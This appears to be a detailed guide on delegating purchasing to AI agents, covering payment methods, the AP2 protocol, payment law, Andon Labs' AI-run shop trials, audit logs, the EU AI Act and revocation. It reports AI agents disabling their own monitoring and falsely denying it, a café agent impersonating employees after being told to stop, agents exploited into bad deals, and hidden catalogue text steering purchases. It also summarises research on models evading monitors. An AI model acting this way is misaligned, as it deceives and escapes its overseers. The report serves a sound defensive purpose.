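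A company card is the easiest option to set up. Synctera, which helps businesses offer banking services, publishes sample cardholder terms in which the bank issues the card to the employer, and the employee who carries it is only an authorised user. The employee must keep the card number and PIN secret, so typing them into an AI agent could break the terms. The retailer should instead get the agent its own card number. Many issuers can then cap each payment at $5,000 and restrict the card to certain sellers, although the bank usually won't know what the agent is buying.

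For suppliers that prefer bank transfers, the retailer could open a second account, top it up to $40,000 every 30 days and let the AI agent pay only from there, so that it can't spend payroll money. But the agent could still commit the retailer to debts larger than the account balance. If the account holds $10,000 and the agent makes a binding order for $45,000 of chairs on credit, the supplier can pursue the retailer for the other $35,000.

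The retailer should also check that the sub-account is a real bank account. Some financial technology companies pool their customers' money at a bank and keep their own ledger of who owns what. When Synapse, an American company that kept such ledgers, went bankrupt in 2024, its records didn't match the banks' and many people lost access to their savings.

A retailer that files for bankruptcy to reorganise can normally keep paying for new stock, but it needs the court's permission to pay for stock it received before the filing. An AI agent working through unpaid invoices could easily pay for the earlier stock without that permission, so someone has to suspend its access to the retailer's money on the day of the filing.

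With escrow, a neutral company holds the money until an agreed condition is met, such as the delivery of 100 undamaged chairs. If the retailer and the supplier disagree, the escrow holder can keep the money or pay it into court. The fees and delay are hard to justify for routine orders, but escrow would suit a large purchase from a new supplier. A warehouse employee should confirm the delivery, because escrow gives little protection if the AI agent can release the money by reporting that the chairs have arrived.

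A crypto wallet stores private keys, secret numbers that authorise transfers on a shared digital ledger. Anyone with the keys can move the funds, whether or not they have any right to them. If only the software has the keys, the retailer has no bank to ring to stop a transfer and usually can't reverse one afterwards. Issuers of some stablecoins (digital tokens that track the dollar) can freeze tokens at an address, but nobody can do this for bitcoin. Keeping a copy of the keys helps only if the retailer moves the money before the software does. A wallet that needs a second key, held by the purchasing manager, is much safer.

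The retailer's best choice is a dedicated card for suppliers that accept cards and a capped sub-account for those that don't. Neither requires a separate company to own the funds.

### How a signed payment mandate works

A card limit controls how much an AI agent spends but not what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to attach the user's permission to the purchase itself. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy certain goods, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that it may pay for them.

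Mandates can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the AI agent has found anything to buy, while a closed mandate covers one exact basket of goods at one price. A user who is present can approve the closed mandates herself. Otherwise she signs open ones in advance, and the AI agent signs the closed ones later.

Suppose the retailer's purchasing manager wants 100 chairs for no more than $5,000 and is about to leave for the day. The purchase would work like this:

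1. The AI agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. They contain her limits, an expiry time, and the AI agent's public key, which others can use to verify its signature.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the drafts, and she signs them. This is a screen that runs on conventional code. AP2 does not allow a language model to perform this role.
3. The AI agent puts together an order with the supplier, whose system returns a signed checkout for 100 chairs at $4,500.
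4. The AI agent signs closed mandates for this order. They include a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone changed 100 chairs to 1,000, the codes would no longer match.
5. The AI agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. The provider compares the purchase with the manager's limits and returns a payment credential.
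6. The AI agent passes this credential and the checkout mandates to the supplier, whose system checks them against its own offer and the manager's limits.
7. The supplier's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The supplier and the processor issue signed receipts.

AP2's main strength is that its designers treat the AI agent as a potential attacker and require every verification step to run in conventional code. Hidden text in a catalogue could lead the AI agent to try to buy 1,000 chairs, but the credential provider should refuse to release $45,000. The checks would not stop the AI agent from picking the more expensive of two chairs that both fit the mandate.

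The AI agent also drafts the limits, and under AP2, developers decide how the software works out what the user wants. So the manager still has to check the draft before she signs.

AP2 also suits single purchases better than ongoing budgets. To prevent an AI agent from making several purchases on one open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the last one. The retailer's $40,000 allowance is hard to reconcile with this rule, although developers can define new kinds of limit. The rule also relies on the AI agent to obey it, even though AP2's designers distrust the agent, so a careful credential provider would keep its own record of which mandates the agent has used.

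### Who controls the standards

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards for logging in without passwords, according to Google's announcement, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The alliance set up two working groups on 28 April 2026, according to Forkast. One deals with how users delegate actions to AI agents. At launch, its chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The FIDO Alliance says the other group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by AI agents, starting from AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard.

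The transfer makes AP2 less dependent on Google, but most of the companies in charge stand to earn money when AI agents buy things, and none of the chairs comes from a consumer group. This matters because, as FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues, private rules will determine how companies classify and dispute these payments long before courts or legislatures do.

AP2 is one of several systems for payments by AI agents. EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by AI agents. It would let sellers, card issuers and networks find out what a consumer authorised, information they don't routinely share today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa has its own wallet for AI agents, Visa CLI, and released a new version in November, according to PYMNTS's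 *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). The retailer should therefore ask each supplier which standard it accepts before building a system around one standard.

### When the user authorised the AI agent but not the purchase

Suppose the retailer's owner gives a shopping AI agent access to her personal bank account and asks it to buy a desk for under $400, but it buys one for $900. If she had signed a mandate, the payment should have failed. Without one, she has to ask her bank for the money back.

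American law limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorised payments if they notify their bank properly. The limit is typically $50 for credit cards and can reach $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). But the $900 payment may not count as unauthorised.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the federal Regulation E govern debit card payments and bank transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if a consumer gives someone her credentials to make payments for her, the law presumes that those payments are authorised, even when they go beyond what she intended. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, similarly warns that consumers may have to pay for their AI agents' mistakes.

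It is unclear whether software counts as someone the owner gave her credentials to. Chargeflow, a company that sells tools for payment disputes, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the US consumer finance regulator as of November 2026. But the owner probably loses either way, because she gave the AI agent access if the law treats it like a person, and made the payment herself if it is only a tool. She can still protect herself against further payments by telling the bank that the AI agent no longer has her permission.

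The owner would have been better off paying by credit card. A credit card payment is authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. But the Truth in Lending Act lets consumers dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. An owner who paid by card should therefore refuse the desk, or at least leave it in its box, and complain promptly.

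Companies that provide wallets for AI agents may have the same duties as banks. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, Regulation E covers any business that holds a consumer's account, or that issues a means of access to one and agrees to provide electronic transfers.

The furniture retailer can't use Regulation E, which protects only consumers. For transfers from company accounts, state law generally puts the loss on the customer if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. An AI agent that logs in with the retailer's own credentials will pass that procedure even when it pays for something the retailer never wanted. The retailer has a better chance with a claim against the software provider, and Goodwin thinks the real risk lies in such disputes.

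Under the European Union's current payments directive, PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her payment provider, as Ashurst explains. She can consent to a series of payments, so whether an AI agent's purchases are authorised may depend on whether the terms treat her approval of the agent as approval of whatever it buys. If they don't, the provider must normally refund her.

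PSD2 also requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The customer must prove her identity with two independent elements from three categories, which Freshfields (2026) lists as knowledge, possession and inherence. Typical examples are a password, a phone and a fingerprint. An AI agent cannot provide a fingerprint, and a user who must confirm every purchase on her phone has delegated little. But if the bank skips a required check, it generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently.

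PSD2 may help the owner even if she authorised the payment. She has eight weeks to request a refund if the seller initiated the charge, she had not agreed to an exact amount, and the sum was larger than she could reasonably have expected. Legislators had hotels and car hire in mind, but a desk at more than twice her limit might qualify. Companies can agree to give up this protection, so the retailer would have to check its contract.

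These rules will soon change. In April 2026, the Council of the EU published final compromise texts of a regulation and a directive to replace PSD2, according to PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026). European projects for payments by AI agents were still pilots in March 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026), so banks and courts have had little practice applying the current rules to such payments.

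### Andon Labs' vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gives AI agents real businesses to run to see how they fail. It began with a vending machine at Anthropic. A version of Anthropic's Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, had to buy stock from wholesalers and make a profit. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes a warning from its instructions: "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Claudius lost money. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost, and it told people it was a human in a blue blazer.

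By August 2025, the company had seven machines in various offices, with total sales of more than $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In the worst case, an AI agent held a "Happy Hour" and sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. By its own count, it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 in return for $40. After a customer asked whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

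Andon Labs could treat these promises as a joke because the customers worked at the host companies. An ordinary shop would have to rely on the law of mistake, which would probably excuse it from selling a Cybertruck for $1 but not from honoring a generous discount on a lamp.

Staff also kept some controls beyond a budget. They handled refunds manually, and a human reviewer stopped an email in which an AI agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a customer who claimed to have $1 million.

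Anthropic later gave Claudius newer models and better tools. It reports that Claudius became good at finding stock and setting profitable prices, but that its eagerness to please still made it easy to exploit. Wall Street Journal journalists testing a similar machine persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The OECD's computer-generated summary, *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), puts the losses from the vending trials at over $1,000.

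The trials were an unusually hard test because people at most sites tried to trick the software several times a day. But Andon Labs' interventions probably made the results look better.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In a larger experiment in 2026, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. The only conditions were that Luna spend less than that sum and make a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The rent was $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, so the lease alone committed the company to $270,000 over three years, more than twice Luna's budget.

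Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the shop's brand, prices and opening hours, stocked it with books, candles, prints and games, and commissioned a mural. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, put 999 of them on sale, and tried to hire a painter who was in Afghanistan. A $100,000 cap would not prevent mistakes this small, but the furniture retailer's stock rule would have held the seat cover order.

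*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consulting a "Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. The post is weak evidence, because AI agents can be wrong about their own businesses. One of Andon Labs' vending agents invented a four-person pricing team and gave its members names.

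Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The company wrote in its launch post that, for now, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

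In August 2026, one worker lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's account suggests Luna had a smaller part in the dismissal than the headlines implied. Luna had written an attendance policy, issued warnings and arranged extra training, but then lost track of the policy. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

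The shop has not made money. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The Next Web reported that the shop had not made a profit by August, and Slashdot's summary of a reporter's visit in September describes it as having no customers and losing money fast.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

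Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with human baristas and an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The café's budget was about $21,000. By May, it had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). Some of the spending went on opening costs, and some on supplies the café did not need. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes Mona ordering 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove.

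Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the software's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that window, Mona has no record of it. A purchasing system that stores every order separately, as the furniture retailer's does, would avoid this problem.

Business did not improve later in the year. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running Mona often cost at least as much as the café earned that day.

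Mona was better at paperwork. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. According to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, it could apply to the police for the permit because the application did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to log in and sign documents. BankID identifies a particular person, so an application that required it would have needed a human.

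Without an identity check, an AI agent can also impersonate people. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. The company told it to stop, but it did it again under a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An official who relied on those emails would have believed that a particular person was responsible for them. Giving the AI agent its own clearly labelled email address is sensible, but Andon Labs' experience suggests that the system should also block messages signed with anyone else's name.

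### Which powers people kept

The trials sound as though software ran three kinds of business alone, but people kept several of the most important powers.

| Matter | What the AI agent did | What people or the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Fitted out and ran the shop | Signed the lease and owed the rent |
| Stock | Chose and ordered it | Provided the money and bore the losses |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and made offers | Employed the workers and guaranteed their pay |
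| Dismissal | Recommended it when prompted | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |
| Permits | Applied for outdoor seating | Ordered an end to emails in employees' names |
| Vending refunds | Passed on customers' requests | Decided and paid them |
| Profits | None of its own | Belonged to Andon Labs, if there were any |

Luna, the software, could offer people jobs, but a company had to take responsibility for the employment contracts because Luna could not owe anyone a salary.

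Andon Labs may have left its staff too little power. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily of Beth Israel Deaconess tried to buy mugs at the San Francisco shop while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash or a card because nobody had authorised her to take payments. The purchase took about two weeks of emails. The furniture retailer should name an employee who can order stock and pay suppliers whenever the AI agent is unavailable.

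## Keeping records that prove what the AI agent did

If the furniture retailer and a supplier dispute an order, the AI agent cannot testify. Their lawyers will have to rely on an audit trail, a record from which others can reconstruct what an AI agent did and on whose authority. Under contract law, the outcome often depends on facts that only such a record can supply. For example, an order for 1,000 chairs can result from either a slip or a bad forecast, and the retailer may need the software's saved data to show that it was a slip.

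### What the record has to prove

Someone who reads the audit trail later should be able to establish:

- who gave the AI agent its power, and whether that person was entitled to give it
- what limits applied at the time
- what the AI agent saw and did
- what it told the counterparty
- who could have stopped it

Ordinary computer logs show what the software did better than they show its authority to do it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. A delegation credential doesn't close this gap, because it can't prove that the purchasing manager was entitled to sign it. The retailer should therefore file the board minute or job description that gives her that power.

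Blycha and colleagues go further and propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified legal person, along with legal terms that software checks before each action. This could help a supplier that receives orders from strangers. A retailer with a short list of approved suppliers can get much of the benefit from its own files and supply agreements.

The record must also make sense to an outsider. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically comply with a recording duty and still fail as evidence, because a reader can't tell what its items mean or how they relate. For example, the number 5,000 in a log could be a spending limit, a price or a quantity of chairs.

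### The entry for one order

This is what the retailer's ordering system could record when the AI agent buys 100 chairs:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 1, order 114; 12 January 2027, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Principal | The furniture company |
| Source of the power | The purchasing manager's signed delegation, and the company document that entitles her to make it |
| AI agent | Its identifier, the model version and the version of its standing instructions |
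| Limits in force | Version 3 of the delegation, valid until 31 March 2027 and still in force at 10:42:06 |
| What the AI agent saw | A stock report (40 chairs left, 185 sold in eight weeks) and a saved copy of the supplier's catalogue page |
| Checks | Approved supplier; $4,500 against a limit of $5,000; 30-day total of $21,700 against $40,000; stock of 140 chairs against 185. All passed |
| What it did | Ordered 100 chairs at $45 each, including delivery |
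| What it told the supplier | The full text of the order, which identifies the sender as an AI agent |
| Who could have stopped it | The purchasing manager or her deputy, until the supplier confirmed. The system alerted neither, because the order passed |
| Codes | The previous entry's code and this entry's code |

The saved catalogue page matters because the supplier controls the original. If the page contained a hidden instruction to buy the more expensive chairs, the supplier could delete it before anyone looked. The version numbers matter because a provider can update its model or standing instructions overnight, and an expert who wants to repeat the purchase needs to know which versions were in use.

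The supplier's confirmation, the delivery and any refund each get a new entry under the same order number. Anyone who finds a mistake in an old entry adds a correction and leaves the original unchanged.

Keeping records is harder when a company uses several AI agents for one purchase. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log captures the whole decision, because the evidence is scattered across the agents. One may have compared prices, another chosen the quantity, and a third sent the order. The company should at least make each agent record the same order number, so that a person can match their records.

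### How a hash chain exposes later changes

The retailer can edit a log on its own computer, and a supplier's lawyer will point this out. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. The system gives each entry a hash, the same kind of short code that ties a signed payment mandate to one checkout, and calculates it from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character codes, but a toy rule shows the principle. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the order's value in dollars, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The example log has three entries, and the first uses 0 as the previous code. The last column shows the codes after someone changes the first amount to $4,050.

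| Entry | Calculation | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chairs, $4,500, sent | 7 × 0 + 4,500 = 4,500 | 38 | 73 |
| 2. Tables, $3,000, held for approval | 7 × 38 + 3,000 = 3,266 | 65 | 19 |
| 3. Desks, $1,900, rejected | 7 × 65 + 1,900 = 2,355 | 27 | 93 |

If the culprit changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the first entry's code gets 73, while the code in the log is still 38. If he also replaces the 38 with 73, the second entry's code no longer matches. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every later code, and the chain then ends in 93 instead of 27.

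A computer can do that recalculation very quickly, so the chain offers little protection if the culprit controls the only copy. He gets caught if someone else has the old final code stored where he can't alter it. For instance, the retailer could email the latest code to its accountant every evening. Deleting the last few entries leaves a shorter chain with no visible break, but the accountant's copy would expose that too.

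The toy rule is too weak for real use because an order for $4,597 gives the same code as one for $4,500. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

Even a perfect chain does not show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If an AI agent orders 1,000 chairs and records 100, the chain preserves the false number. It also can't reveal an order that nobody recorded. South and colleagues define auditability as the ability of all parties to check that claims and credentials remain unaltered, which is narrower than finding out what happened. To reduce the risk of false entries, the retailer's ordering system should copy the details from the order it sends instead of relying on the AI agent's description.

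### Who should keep the records

Several parties see some part of a purchase, and each has a different reason to get it wrong.

| Record keeper | What it can record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Searches, drafts and written reasoning | It may omit or misdescribe its own acts |
| Retailer, as principal | The delegation, the checks and every order that goes through its system | It has a stake in any dispute, and it misses orders placed elsewhere |
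| Supplier | The order as it arrived, and its own replies | It has a stake in any dispute too |
| Payment provider | The amount, time, recipient and means of payment | It often doesn't know what the AI agent bought, or why |
| Outside party, such as an accountant | Dated copies of the codes, or of the whole log | It depends on what others send it |

The retailer should keep the main log, because its business needs the details, and give the codes to an outsider. Once a month, its bookkeeper can compare the log with bank and supplier statements. This old accounting practice catches things that a hash chain misses. A payment of $1,200 with no matching entry suggests that the AI agent found a way around the ordering system. If the log shows an order for 100 chairs and the supplier's statement shows 1,000, somebody has to find out where the numbers diverged.

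Consumers are in a weaker position, since the company that runs their AI agent often holds the only detailed record. *Right to History* (2026) argues that people should be entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of everything an AI agent does on their own hardware. The same right makes sense for hosted services, because a user with a complaint about a purchase would otherwise have to ask the company she is complaining about for the evidence. But someone who controls the whole record can rewrite it, so a user's log would be more credible if an outsider held the codes.

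### When AI agents weaken their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which AI agents interfered with the systems monitoring them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the first happened on 3 October, when an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts.

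OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October. An agent assigned to migrate a program removed the program's connection to a monitoring system to match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and both read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Two incidents at one company aren't enough to show how common the behaviour is.

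The same mistake could easily happen in a furniture business. A purchasing manager might tell the AI agent to stop sending her notifications during a stocktake, and the agent might also turn off the warnings about orders over the limit, even though she never meant to change the delegation. The ordering system should therefore write the log and send the warnings from an account that the agent cannot access, so that it cannot turn off the warnings however it interprets her instruction.

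The false denial matters even more for evidence, because the user could have discovered the truth by inspecting the program but not by believing the agent. A retailer investigating a missing entry should likewise check the system's settings and the supplier's copy of the order before asking the AI agent for an explanation.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many AI agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. This text is tempting to use as evidence because it seems to be a written explanation of the agent's actions, whereas courts usually have to infer what a human employee was thinking.

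The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before their release, warned on 2 December 2026 that this source of evidence is weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

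OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied the same two abilities. They found that better initial training and some changes to model design could let models do more without writing down their reasoning. Later training, through trial and reward or on text written by other models, could increase models' control over what the reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

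This evidence doesn't show how often the written reasoning behind an ordinary purchase is misleading. A model that can hide its reasoning may have no cause to do so when it orders chairs. The retailer should save the text and use it to decide what to check. If the AI agent wrote that the stock report showed demand for 1,000 chairs, the bookkeeper can open the saved report to check. If the two conflict, the report is better evidence of the data the agent was given.

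Records of actions also have limits. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor with access only to their actions. AISI also thinks that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that gains in capability should not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A company choosing between two AI agents of similar quality could apply that principle by picking the one whose work is easier to inspect.

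### What the EU AI Act requires

The retailer keeps good logs mostly to protect itself, but the European Union's AI Act will make them compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after its release.

The Act assigns duties to both the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Both must keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.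 Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

These duties do not apply yet. In May 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the updated version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

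Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that most of the substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its intended use. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include recruitment and credit scoring, but not buying furniture for a shop, so the logging rules probably wouldn't apply even to a European version of the retailer's AI agent. They would probably cover an agent that interviewed and selected job applicants in Europe, as Luna did in San Francisco, or one that decided which customers could buy a sofa on credit.

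An AI system used in a listed field is not always high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) mentions an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. Software that only books interview rooms might qualify for this exception. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples, and a company unsure how its system would be classified should compare its own use with them.

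General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, because people can use them for almost anything. The Act goes by the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. It also excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer. *Right to History* therefore goes too far in treating everyone who runs an AI agent on personal hardware as provider, deployer and overseer at once. A homeowner who uses an agent to buy a desk isn't a deployer, though a freelancer who uses one to screen job applicants may have duties under the Act.

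The high-risk rules give companies a lot of freedom over what a log contains. The Act sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) stresses that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability, not a particular technical design, so a company can comply without a hash chain.

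An AI agent outside the high-risk categories may still have to identify itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that Article 50 requires disclosure when people interact with an AI system. If a European retailer's AI agent negotiates by email with a salesperson, the log should include the message disclosing to her that she was dealing with software.

Keeping logs also does not satisfy the separate duty of human oversight in Article 14. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) emphasises that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. A company could store flawless logs for six months and still breach that duty because nobody could intervene.

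### Who reads the log

Suppose the retailer's AI agent places 50 orders a month and takes 40 recorded steps for each, such as opening a catalogue page or comparing two prices. The purchasing manager can read 50 order entries in one short sitting, but she won't read 2,000 steps, and she needs them only when an entry looks odd. The system should therefore show her one entry per order and store the steps under it.

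A chain with 10,000 orders a month has to check a sample of them. If 1% of its orders are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty order. If only one order in 1,000 is faulty, the chance falls to about 26%, so sampling is good for finding common problems but likely to miss a rare, expensive one.

Alarms suit rare events that someone can describe in advance. The retailer might want one for any order that the system rejects, any change to the AI agent's version and any payment without a matching entry. It also needs an alarm for when the AI agent stops logging, since that produces no suspicious entries. If a harmless test entry is due every hour, the system can alert a person when one fails to arrive. The list of alarms should stay short, because people tire of them as they do of approval requests.

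Companies can also use a second AI system to review the first one's actions and reasoning, which AISI describes as common practice. The reviewer can check every step, but hidden text that misled the purchasing agent might mislead the reviewer too. It is safer to let the reviewer pick extra entries for a person to read than to let it approve orders by itself.

Someone whose own work isn't covered by the log should read it. The purchasing manager wrote the limits and approved the exceptions, so she may be slow to notice a mistake in them. In a small company, the bookkeeper can read a sample of the entries instead.

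A full log also creates risks, because it may contain customers' addresses, employees' emails and anything else the AI agent opened. The system should never record passwords or full card numbers, and the retailer should delete personal details when it no longer needs them. Deletion would normally break a hash chain, so the system can store sensitive text separately and put only a hash of it in the chain. It can add random characters to the text before hashing so that nobody can guess a short text from its hash. The retailer can later delete the text and the random characters without breaking the chain.

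How long to keep the rest depends on who might sue. The AI Act's six months would be too short for the retailer, because American law generally allows four years to bring a claim over a sale of goods. Order entries take up little space, so the retailer can keep them for all four years and discard most of the detailed steps earlier.

Trade secrets require a similar separation. In a dispute over an order of chairs, the supplier has good reason to see the entries for that order, but not its competitors' prices. If the chain contains only a hash of each entry's contents, the retailer can disclose the disputed entries in full and give the supplier only the hashes of the others. The supplier can then check that the disclosed entries belong to the chain without learning what the others contain.

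The provider's secrets are harder to deal with, because the retailer may never have seen the standing instructions that explain a bad purchase. Delaware's draft bill for companies managed by AI agents has its own rules on records and secrecy, but an ordinary customer must rely on its contract. The retailer should ask the provider to preserve every version of those instructions and to show the relevant one to a court or an independent expert in a dispute.

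## Revoking the power

Suppose the provider updates the model behind the furniture retailer's AI agent, and the agent starts picking the most expensive chairs in every catalogue. Each order stays within the limits, so the ordering system accepts it. The purchasing manager decides to revoke the agent's power. Revocation means that the principal withdraws a power it has delegated. With software, this involves three separate acts, and any of them can happen without the others.

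| Act | How the retailer does it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| End the authority | The manager withdraws the delegation in writing and tells the suppliers | Running software with working credentials |
| Disable the credentials | The credential issuer, the bank and the suppliers cancel the AI agent's tokens, card number and passwords | Other ways to order, such as email |
| Stop the software | The retailer or the provider shuts it down | Credentials that someone has copied, and orders awaiting a reply |

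A manager who only shuts down the software leaves its card number valid. If she only withdraws the delegation, the software keeps ordering chairs without permission. Hohfeld distinguished legal power from physical ability, and withdrawing the delegation removes only the legal power.

Companies already sell tools for the technical steps. Blycha and colleagues describe OpenShell, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia that runs AI agents in sealed environments. When OpenShell restarts an environment, it issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones. Nvidia says one of its hardware designs can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its environment. Neither tool notifies a supplier that the agent's authority has ended.

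The manager should block new orders in the ordering system first, then cancel the credentials and notify the suppliers, and shut down the software last, after saving its records. None of these steps should rely on the AI agent's cooperation, since agents at OpenAI have weakened their own monitoring.

### What ends and what survives

Revocation ends actual authority immediately, except that a human legal agent keeps hers until she has notice of it. It does not undo what the agent has already done. The table follows the retailer's AI agent through that morning, assuming courts treat it like a legal agent.

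| Time | Event | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | The AI agent orders $4,500 worth of chairs, and the supplier confirms | Bound. The contract survives the revocation |
| 9:55 | It orders $3,000 worth of tables from another supplier, which doesn't reply yet | Not bound yet. The retailer can usually withdraw the order if its message arrives before the supplier accepts |
| 10:00 | The manager revokes the authority but leaves the software running | Actual authority ends |
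| 10:05 | The AI agent orders $2,000 worth of desks from a supplier that hasn't heard, and the supplier confirms | Probably bound, through apparent authority |
| 10:15 | The suppliers read the manager's notice | Apparent authority ends |
| 10:20 | The AI agent orders more desks, and the supplier's software confirms | Probably not bound |

The 9:55 order is easy to overlook. The AI agent had authority when it sent the order, so it remains an open offer after the revocation, and the manager has to withdraw it separately. She therefore needs a list of unanswered orders as well as a list of suppliers.

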